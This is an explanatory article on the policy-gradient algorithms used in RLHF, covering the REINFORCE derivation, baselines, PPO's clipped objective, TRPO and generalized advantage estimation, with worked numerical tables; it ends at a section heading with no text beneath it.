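# Policy-Gradient Algorithms in RLHF: PPO, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out and GRPO

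## What is trained in RLHF, and what is a policy gradient?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to write responses people prefer. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Drawing one token after another produces a response. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside supervised instruction tuning and a newer stage that uses verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as whether the final answer is correct. The same algorithms are used for human preferences and verifiable rewards. The three central ones are proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization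 (GRPO). All three descend from REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, and differ mainly in what they subtract from the reward and how they keep each update small.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of the standard three-stage pipeline. In the first stage, contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts by supervised learning. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a complete response y and returns a single score r(x, y). The third stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.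 Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward model's training assumes that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding 10 to every score would leave the model's fit to the human data unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Ouyang and colleagues chose the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations had an average score of 0.

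### The objective

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the policy, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The aim is a high average score, with a restraint:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

The first expectation is over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from the policy. The reference model π_ref is a frozen network, usually the one produced by the supervised stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

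Since the divergence is itself an average over responses, it can go inside the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

and this quantity, the shaped reward, has the same expectation as the objective above. With β = 0.1, a response that the policy produces four times as often as the reference does loses 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, from its score. (Implementations differ on whether to fold the penalty into the reward or to add it to the loss separately.) The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a reliable one only for text resembling what it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues give that reason and a further one: in some of their tasks people judged nothing but the style of a continuation, and the penalty had to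 supply the coherence.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the solution to this problem: the best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). If a prompt had only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference and one point apart in reward, the best policy would give the better one a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and almost 1 at β = 0.1. But turning these proportions into probabilities requires a sum over every possible response, and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^510 sequences of a hundred tokens. Training therefore samples a few responses, scores them, and improves the policy in small steps.

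### Why the reward cannot be differentiated through the text

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to carry the derivative of a loss back through each layer to the weights. In RLHF, sampling interrupts this process. The policy computes probabilities, tokens are drawn at random from them, and the reward model scores those tokens. A slight change to a weight changes the probabilities slightly, but the token drawn either stays the same or switches to a different one. The score therefore has no derivative with respect to the weights along this path.

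Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when one can differentiate through a random draw. This is possible for a normal distribution, because one can write the draw as μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable that does not depend on the parameters, and differentiate with respect to μ and σ. The approach fails in general for a unit that outputs 0 or 1, and choosing a token is the same kind of case with many possible outputs instead of two.

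Strictly speaking, the objective J(θ) is differentiable with respect to the policy, although *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) states that it is not. J(θ) is a sum of probabilities times rewards, and the probabilities are smooth functions of θ. We can't differentiate through the sampled text, but we can estimate the gradient another way. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to estimate the gradient of an expectation, calls differentiating through the sample the "pathwise" approach and the alternative the score-function estimator, which is the policy gradient.

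### REINFORCE, step by step

Fix one prompt x, and for the moment treat the reward of each response as a fixed number. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y)

and its gradient, writing ∇ for the derivative with respect to all the weights, is

∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x).

This is correct but useless as it stands, since it is again a sum over all responses, and ∇π_θ is not a probability distribution from which one could sample. The chain rule for the logarithm gives ∇ log π_θ = ∇π_θ / π_θ, which rearranges to

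∇π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) ∇ log π_θ(y | x).

Substituting this puts the probability back in front of each term:

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ].

The gradient is now an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled response, we compute the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely and multiply it by the response's reward. We then average the results. The reward is only a multiplier, so we don't need to differentiate it. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) notes that the reward need not be a continuous function of the sample, which is why the method works equally well with a reward model's score and with a simple pass or fail.

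The shaped reward contains log π_θ, so it depends on θ, and the product rule adds a term that the derivation omitted, E[ ∇R ] = −β E[ ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]. This term is exactly zero because the expected value of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is zero, as the proof about baselines shows. An implementation can therefore compute the shaped reward first and then hold it constant when taking the gradient.

Williams named the method REINFORCE, a laborious acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In present notation the update is

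θ ← θ + α (R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

where α is the learning rate and b, the "offset", is the baseline. Williams proved that the average update equals α times the true gradient. In statistical language the estimate has no bias: bias is the gap between an estimator's average and the quantity it estimates, and variance is the scatter of single estimates around their average. Freedom from bias says nothing about scatter. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) repeats the usual verdict on this estimator, unbiased under mild conditions but possibly of high variance. Nor did Williams have a general proof that the procedure converges.

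A response is a sequence of tokens, and the formula has to come down to that level before anyone can compute it. Write y_t for the t-th token and s_t for the prefix, which is the prompt plus all tokens before y_t. The model generates left to right, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

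log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | s_t).

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 make a response of probability 0.1, and their logarithms, −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. Gradients add in the same way, so

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) ].

In a general reinforcement-learning problem, the probability of a sequence would also include factors for the behavior of the environment. Text generation doesn't need them, because the next prefix is always the old one with a token appended. This keeps the program short, as Lambert shows. It adds up the token log-probabilities and multiplies the sum by the reward term, and automatic differentiation then computes the gradient.

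Every token in the response therefore receives the same weight, regardless of how much it contributed to the reward. Williams had already studied episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, and reported that learning was especially slow because the method spreads credit or blame uniformly over all the preceding steps. One can also treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward, which is the contextual-bandit view. Ouyang and colleagues called their setup a bandit environment. For plain REINFORCE, the two descriptions give the same gradient.

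### Why a baseline does no harm

The baseline b is a number subtracted from the reward. To see that it leaves the average gradient alone, take the term it contributes and run the log-derivative step backwards:

E[ b ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] = b Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ∇π_θ(y | x) / π_θ(y | x) = b ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the derivative of their sum is zero. The same argument with b = −β shows that the extra term from the shaped reward is also zero.

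The proof moves b outside the sum over responses, which is valid only if b does not vary with the response drawn. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that, for language models, the baseline must be independent of y given x. It may depend on the prompt, and it may be random, like the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Using the response's own reward as its baseline would violate the independence condition and make every estimate zero. The same argument applies at each token position, because the next-token probabilities also sum to 1. A token-level baseline may therefore depend on the whole prefix s_t but not on y_t.

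The benefit of a baseline is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 11 and 10, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy has one adjustable number per response, its logit (z₁ and z₂), and the probability of the first response is e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂). The derivative of the expected reward with respect to z₁ is 0.5 × 0.5 × (11 − 10) = 0.25. REINFORCE estimates this derivative from single sampled responses. The derivative of the sampled response's log-probability with respect to z₁ is 0.5 if the first response is sampled and −0.5 if the second is.

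| Response drawn | Reward | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 10 | −0.5 | −5.0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 10.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both columns average 0.25, consistent with the proof. With the baseline, every draw gives exactly this value. Without it, each estimate is off by 5.25, which is 21 times the true gradient, so it would take an average over 441 draws to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

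This scatter can move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the second, worse response is sampled first. Without a baseline, its reward of 10 greatly increases its own probability, and one update cuts the probability of the better response from 0.5 to 0.27. With the baseline, the same sample raises the probability of the better response to 0.51. Williams described the general case. If rewards are always positive and b is zero, the probabilities follow a biased random walk that can settle on the worse output, whereas any baseline between the two rewards makes every step favor the better one. Human comparisons do not determine the overall level of a reward model's scores, so the large part that 11 and 10 have in common is arbitrary, and an algorithm should not be sensitive to it.

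The baseline of 10.5 removes all scatter only when the two responses are equally likely. If the first response already has probability 0.9, the expected reward is 10.9. Using that as the baseline gives estimates of 0.01 or 0.81 for a true gradient of 0.09, while a baseline of 10.1 would remove all scatter. Williams knew that the average reward is not the baseline with the least variance, but he noted that the better baseline is harder to estimate and that early simulations had found only a slight gain in speed from it. The average still reduces scatter greatly, since the estimates in this second case would be 1.1 or −9 with no baseline.

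### Advantages, critics and old policies

The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, A, which is how much better a response or a token did than expected. The value function, V(s_t), is the average final reward when the current policy completes the response from prefix s_t. The advantage of a token is the expected reward once that token is added, minus V(s_t). V cannot be computed exactly for a language model, so a second network, called the critic, is trained to predict it. The critic is commonly a large language model too, and Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model. If the critic serves only as a baseline, the proof above applies, and bad predictions increase variance but introduce no bias. Bootstrapping, which replaces the observed reward with the critic's prediction at a later prefix, can introduce bias.

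A second complication is that some updates use responses from an older version of the model. The expectation in the policy gradient is over responses from the current policy, so each update calls for fresh samples. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the method as on-policy by nature. But generating text takes a lot of compute, so several updates often share one batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. From the second update on, the responses come from an earlier version of the model, called the old policy π_old, and training is partly off-policy. The usual correction multiplies each token's term by the probability ratio ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t), which PPO also clips to a narrow range. The old policy is easy to confuse with the reference model π_ref, but Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of his course on the subject that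 π_old changes with every batch or every few steps, whereas π_ref never changes.

The three algorithms use different baselines. PPO subtracts a critic's prediction V(s_t), so each token has its own baseline. RLOO, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) proposed as a replacement for PPO in RLHF, samples G responses to the same prompt and subtracts the average reward of the other G − 1 from each response's reward. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response's own, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. RLOO and GRPO are critic-free methods because they compute their baselines from sampled rewards instead of training a value function.

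Suppose four responses are sampled for one prompt, with shaped rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. REINFORCE without a baseline uses these rewards directly as weights. Because all four are positive, each response's contribution to the update favors making that response more likely, even for the two worst. The best response differs from those two only in having four times the weight.

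## How does PPO's clipped objective work?

Programs usually compute the policy gradient by differentiating the batch average of A_t log π_θ(y_t | s_t), where A_t is the advantage of token t. If several gradient steps reuse the same batch, this gradient is correct only at the first step, and nothing limits how far later steps move the policy. For a token with advantage −1, the expression equals −log π_θ(y_t | s_t), which grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero, so each step lowers the probability further based on a single sample. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reported that reusing a batch this way often led to destructively large updates, and they designed PPO to make the reuse safe.

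### The surrogate objective

The probability ratio ρ_t comes from importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that allows samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. Each sampled token gets its ratio as a weight. Suppose that after some prefix the old policy chose between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, that their advantages are +1 and −1, and that the current policy assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. The expected advantage under the current policy is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A plain average over the old samples would come to 0, but with the ratios 1.6 and 0.4 as weights it comes to 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−1) = 0.6, the right answer. Averaged over all tokens in the batch, the weighted advantage is

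L(θ) = E_t[ ρ_t A_t ]

and it goes by the name of surrogate objective, because the optimizer maximizes it in place of the expected reward.

The correction is incomplete because it accounts for the choice of token after a given prefix, but the prefixes themselves still come from the old policy. A full correction would also multiply by the ratios of all earlier tokens, but a hundred tokens with a ratio of 1.05 each already give a weight of about 131. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) used the simpler form and relied on the fact that the surrogate and the true expected reward have the same gradient at the old policy. A sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate therefore improves the expected reward too, but the gradient doesn't determine how small the step must be.

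### TRPO's constraint

The 2015 paper answers that question with a lower bound. Write J for the expected reward and let L be, for the moment, a discounted sum over the steps of an episode instead of an average. Then

J(θ) ≥ J(θ_old) + L(θ) − C · max_s KL( π_old(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s) ), with C = 4γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

where A_max is the largest absolute advantage and γ is the discount factor, by which reinforcement learning commonly shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Maximizing the right-hand side can never make the policy worse. But at γ = 0.99 the constant C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and Schulman and colleagues note that such a penalty would make the steps very small. RLHF normally uses γ = 1, where C is not even finite, so this form of the guarantee does not carry over to language models at all.

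The practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximizes L(θ) while keeping the average of KL( π_old ‖ π_θ ) over the sampled states below a limit δ. The policies within this limit form the trust region. The constraint limits how far the policy can move from the old policy in a single round of updates, whereas the β penalty in the RLHF objective discourages it from moving away from the reference model throughout training.

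The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how TRPO solves the constrained problem in several steps per update. TRPO first approximates the divergence by a quadratic, ½(θ − θ_old)ᵀ F (θ − θ_old), where the matrix F has a row and a column for every weight in the network. It then finds the direction v = F⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary gradient, using conjugate gradients, an iterative method that multiplies vectors by F without storing F. Finally, it sets the step to √(2δ / vᵀFv) times v and shortens it until the constraint holds. These steps require a lot of computation for large networks, and the 2017 paper adds that TRPO does not work with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or with a policy and critic that share weights.

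A fixed-weight penalty on the divergence would need only ordinary gradients, but according to Schulman and colleagues (2017), no single weight suits different problems, or even the early and late stages of one problem. PPO instead builds the restraint on policy changes into each token's term in the objective.

### The clipped objective, case by case

PPO maximizes

L_clip(θ) = E_t[ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

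where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) equals ρ inside the interval and the nearer endpoint outside it. The usual ε is 0.2. For a token that had probability 0.20 under the old policy, the interval then runs from 0.16 to 0.24, and ratios of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 correspond to current probabilities of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.26.

What matters for training is the gradient of each term. Since π_old is a constant, ∇ρ_t = ∇π_θ / π_old = ρ_t ∇ log π_θ. Where the minimum selects the unclipped term, the token's gradient is therefore ρ_t A_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t), and where it selects a clipped endpoint, the term is constant and the gradient is zero. With ε = 0.2 and advantages of +1 and −1, the six cases are:

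| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient | Weight on ∇ log π_θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | live | 0.7 |
| +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | live | 1.0 |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero | 0 |
| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | live | −1.0 |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | live | −1.3 |

The gradient is zero only when a good token has already become over 20% more likely or a bad token has already become over 20% less likely. In both cases, the policy has moved in the desired direction, and moving further would not increase the objective.

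The minimum matters when the ratio has left the interval on the wrong side, which is below it for a good token and above it for a bad one. A good token can fall from 0.20 to 0.14 because all tokens share the same network weights, and an update that suits other tokens may hurt this one. Clipping alone would give this token the constant value 0.8, so its gradient would be zero and it would be stuck at its reduced probability. The minimum selects 0.7 instead, and the gradient keeps pushing the probability back up. Likewise, when a bad token's probability has risen to 0.26, the minimum keeps the gradient that pushes it back down. According to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), clipping takes effect only where the objective would otherwise improve. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested PPO with the clip but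 without the minimum, and it failed on all their simulated-robot tasks.

The nonzero gradient weights are asymmetric. A good token whose probability has fallen gets a weight smaller than its advantage (for example, 0.7 for an advantage of 1), while a bad token whose probability has risen gets a weight larger in magnitude than its advantage (−1.3 for an advantage of −1, or −10 if the ratio reaches 10). The clipping interval is also relative to the old probability. A token that started at 0.001 loses its upward gradient at 0.0012, whereas one that started at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule most tightly restricts actions the old policy rarely chose, which is a problem if one of those actions is the best.

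When the ratio is exactly 1, the gradient is A_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t), the ordinary policy gradient. Every ratio equals 1 at the first step on a fresh batch, because the current policy and the old policy are then the same network. PPO's first step is therefore identical to a step without clipping, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues observe in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). PPO with only one step per batch is equivalent to a policy gradient with a critic.

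### What clipping does not do

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio beyond the clipping interval, but it does not stop the ratio from going there. Descriptions of PPO often blur this difference. Lambert, for example, writes that clipping ensures the policy cannot change too drastically in a single update. But the gradient vanishes only after the ratio has left the interval, and the step that takes it out can be of any size. If a high learning rate raises the probability of a token with positive advantage from 0.20 to 0.60 in one step, its ratio is 3 and its gradient is zero, so the token contributes nothing to bring the ratio back. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, attribute PPO's failures to stay near the old policy to this lack of a corrective gradient, and propose a quadratic penalty that provides one.

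A ratio can also keep growing after its own gradient has vanished. Other tokens in the batch still have nonzero gradients, and if these point the same way, updating the shared weights moves the clipped token's ratio further outside the interval. Optimizers with momentum add to the effect because they carry part of earlier steps into the next. Wang and colleagues proved that a small step increases the excess whenever the batch gradient has this direction, and they found that 25% to 45% of a million samples met this condition, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on nearly every task, and on three of the tasks over 30% of the ratios ended outside the interval.

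A bound on the sampled token's ratio would not bound the KL divergence either. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is sampled. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the sampled token's ratio is 1, but the divergence from the old policy is about 0.91. For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues used limits between 0.04 and 0.13 for TRPO. The divergence goes to infinity as the third probability goes to zero.

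This is an extreme case, as Xie and colleagues say, because it looks at one sample. The average of |ρ − 1| over many samples from the old policy is exactly twice the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the example that distance is 0.199, and a large batch would reveal it through samples of the second and third tokens. If all the ratios stayed within 0.2 of 1, the distance could not exceed 0.1. Keeping ratios near 1 therefore limits how much the policy changes, but clipping does not guarantee that they stay there. In practice clipping often restrains the policy enough. Engstrom and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO kept the average divergence within TRPO's range on a simulated humanoid, even though its largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit of 1.2.

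### The 2017 experiments

The case for clipping rested at first on a comparison in the 2017 paper. Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged figure hop. They trained for a million timesteps per run and used three random seeds per task, for 21 runs per setting. They averaged the reward over the last 100 episodes of each run, then rescaled it for each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

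| Objective | Average normalized score |
|---|---|
| Surrogate without clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |

The adaptive penalty doubles its weight when the measured divergence from the old policy exceeds 1.5 times a target, and halves it when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5. The result is strong evidence that the policy needs some restraint during ten passes over a batch, but much weaker evidence that the restraint should be clipping, since the gap between clipping and the best penalty (0.08) is smaller than the gap between two choices of ε (0.12). The score of −0.39 is negative only because of one task, HalfCheetah, a running task on which the unrestrained policy ended far below random.

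Later work complicated the picture. The standard PPO code contained a number of extras that the 2017 paper barely described, among them reward scaling, a decaying learning rate and a particular way of initializing the networks. Engstrom and colleagues separated these from the clipping and measured the final reward on three tasks:

| Version of PPO | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
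| Clipping and extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Extras without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| Clipping without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |

By these figures, the extras helped more than clipping did. But in Wang and colleagues' runs, PPO failed on every task when they removed clipping or widened ε to 0.6. The learning rate may explain much of the conflict, because small steps seem to be able to provide much of the benefit of clipping. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each version, and the rates they chose without clipping were roughly five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO.

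We can't infer from the collapse to −0.39 how a language model would behave without clipping, because the 2017 comparison used a very different setup. Its policy had two hidden layers of 64 units, a few thousand weights, and started from random values. It collected 2,048 timesteps at a time and went over them ten times in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps per batch if one simulator is running. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps per batch and Ouyang and colleagues took eight, both starting from a pretrained model that already wrote fluent text. With so few steps, the ratios have much less opportunity to drift, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected under 5% of the loss in their RLHF runs.

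### How PPO came into RLHF

PPO came to be used on language models largely because it was already available. Ziegler and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which had developed PPO, and used the company's public PPO code to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Engstrom and colleagues later examined the extras in the same library. Ziegler's team set the batch size, learning rate and number of passes, and left most other settings at their defaults. Training used two million episodes, each with one prompt and one response. After tuning with 5,000 human comparisons, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. When trained to summarize, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

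Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then used larger models and better human data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they applied PPO to models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They treated each token as a time step and gave one reward for the complete summary. They gave the critic its own network, initialized from the reward model, because the critic's early updates could damage the pretrained policy if the two shared weights. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

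Ouyang and colleagues applied this method to general instructions in 2022, with ε = 0.2 and 256,000 episodes. Their first PPO models got worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension. To counter this, they added a step that is separate from PPO itself, mixing in gradients from the original pretraining task, with eight pretraining examples for every episode.

### The training loop

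The full procedure for a language model is as follows.

1. **Initialize.** Copy the supervised model twice, once as the policy and once as the frozen reference model. Initialize the critic from the reward model.
2. **Generate.** Draw a batch of prompts and sample a response to each from the current policy. Store the log-probability of every sampled token. These stored numbers represent π_old until the next batch.
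3. **Score.** Run the reward model on each complete response and credit the score to its last token.
4. **Charge for drift.** Compute each token's log-probability under the reference model, and subtract β( log π_old(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) from that token's reward. Most tokens then have only this small term as their reward.
5. **Estimate advantages.** Run the critic on every prefix, and combine its predictions with the rewards into one advantage A_t per token, usually by generalized advantage estimation. Hold the advantages constant from here on.
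6. **Update the policy.** Take a minibatch, compute the tokens' log-probabilities under the current weights, and obtain each ratio as ρ_t = exp( log π_θ − log π_old ). A token that has gone from −1.61 to −1.35 has a ratio of about 1.3. Average the clipped objective over the tokens and take a gradient step to increase it.
7. **Update the critic.** On the same minibatch, take a gradient step to reduce the squared error between the critic's predictions and the rewards that followed.
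8. **Reuse, then discard.** Repeat steps 6 and 7 over the remaining minibatches, for one to four passes in typical RLHF work. Then throw the batch away and return to step 2 with the updated policy.

Even a single pass over a batch uses old data if the batch is split into several minibatches. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight and went through it once, so seven of the eight updates used responses from a slightly earlier policy, and clipping could affect those updates.

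The loop needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The old policy does not need a fifth network because its log-probabilities are stored. The reference and reward models are only run, but the critic is trained alongside the policy and can be larger than it. Ouyang and colleagues used a critic with 6 billion parameters for all their PPO models, including the one whose policy had 1.3 billion.

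## How does PPO's critic assign credit to tokens?

The clipped objective multiplies each token's probability ratio by an advantage A_t, but the reward model gives only one score per response. PPO's critic spreads that score over the tokens by crediting a token when the predicted score is higher after it than before it.

### Values, residuals and advantages

The value V(s_t) is the average final reward when generation continues from prefix s_t. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, this is the probability of a correct answer. A token's true advantage is the change in value it causes, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). For the last token, the reward replaces V(s_{t+1}). A wrong step that lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.3 has an advantage of −0.3, whether or not the response ends up correct.

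The simplest estimate of this advantage from the critic's predictions is the temporal-difference residual

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where V now stands for the critic's prediction, r_t for the reward at token t and γ for the discount factor, normally 1 for language models. The prediction after the last token counts as 0. Leaving the KL penalty aside, r_t is zero for every token except the last, where it is the final reward R.

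A residual compares two neighboring predictions. One can also wait for k tokens and compare V(s_t) with V(s_{t+k}) plus any reward that has arrived in the meantime. With γ = 1, this k-step estimate is the sum of k consecutive residuals, because the predictions in between cancel. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, averaged the estimates for all k, with weights (1 − λ)λ^(k−1) that shrink as k grows. The residual δ_{t+l} appears in every estimate with k greater than l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λ^l, so the average simplifies to

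A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) computes advantages backwards from the end of the response, as A_t = δ_t + γλ A_{t+1}. When λ = 0, the advantage is the single residual δ_t. When λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving R − V(s_t), the observed reward minus a baseline.

Lowering λ reduces variance but can add bias. Suppose the policy succeeds half the time from some prefix, and the next token is a "so" that changes nothing, which makes its true advantage 0. With an exact critic, λ = 0 gives 0 every time, while λ = 1 gives +0.5 or −0.5 depending on how the later tokens turn out, and averages to 0 only over many responses. If the critic instead wrongly predicts 0.7 after "so", λ = 0 gives the token +0.2 every time, and averaging over more samples doesn't remove the error. With λ = 1, the wrong prediction doesn't enter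 this token's advantage.

At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so its errors cause no bias. A smaller λ adds bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. On a simulated two-legged robot, they got the best results with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, while λ = 0 performed poorly.

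### A worked example

For example, a critic might predict 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 for the prefixes before each token of a four-token response whose final reward is 2. Without discounting, the residuals are 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

| Token | Predicted value before it | Residual (λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
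| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

From bottom to top, the values in the λ = 0.5 column are 0.5, 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.95, −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.075, and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.2375.

The critic's predicted value falls after the second token, so at λ = 0 PPO would make that token less likely. At λ = 1 its advantage is +0.8, because the response ended better than the critic expected at that point, and PPO would make it more likely. It still gets less credit than the third token, whose advantage is +1.2. At λ = 1, neighboring advantages always differ by the change in predicted value (here 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4), so the critic's predictions determine how tokens rank within a response even when they introduce no bias on average.

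### How the critic learns

The critic outputs one number per prefix, and its training minimizes the squared error

L(φ) = average over t of ( V_φ(s_t) − target_t )²

where φ stands for the critic's weights. Many programs set the target to A_t + V_old(s_t), the GAE advantage plus the prediction that the critic made before the update. In the example, this gives targets of 2, 2, 2 and 2 at λ = 1, which is simply the observed reward at every prefix. At λ = 0 the targets are 1.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 2, so three of the four are the critic's own predictions one token later. At λ = 0.5 they are about 1.24, 1.28, 1.75 and 2.

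A single observed reward is a noisy target, but the prediction that minimizes average squared error is the mean reward from a prefix, which is that prefix's value. Fitting the critic to targets at λ = 1 therefore trains it to predict the value.

PPO must compute a batch's advantages before it trains the critic on that batch. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the critic had already fitted the batch perfectly, every residual would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Some implementations also clip the critic's predictions. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for that prediction clipped to a range around the old one. This removes the incentive to move a prediction far in one round, much as PPO's clipping does for the policy.

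### Why critics fail on long responses

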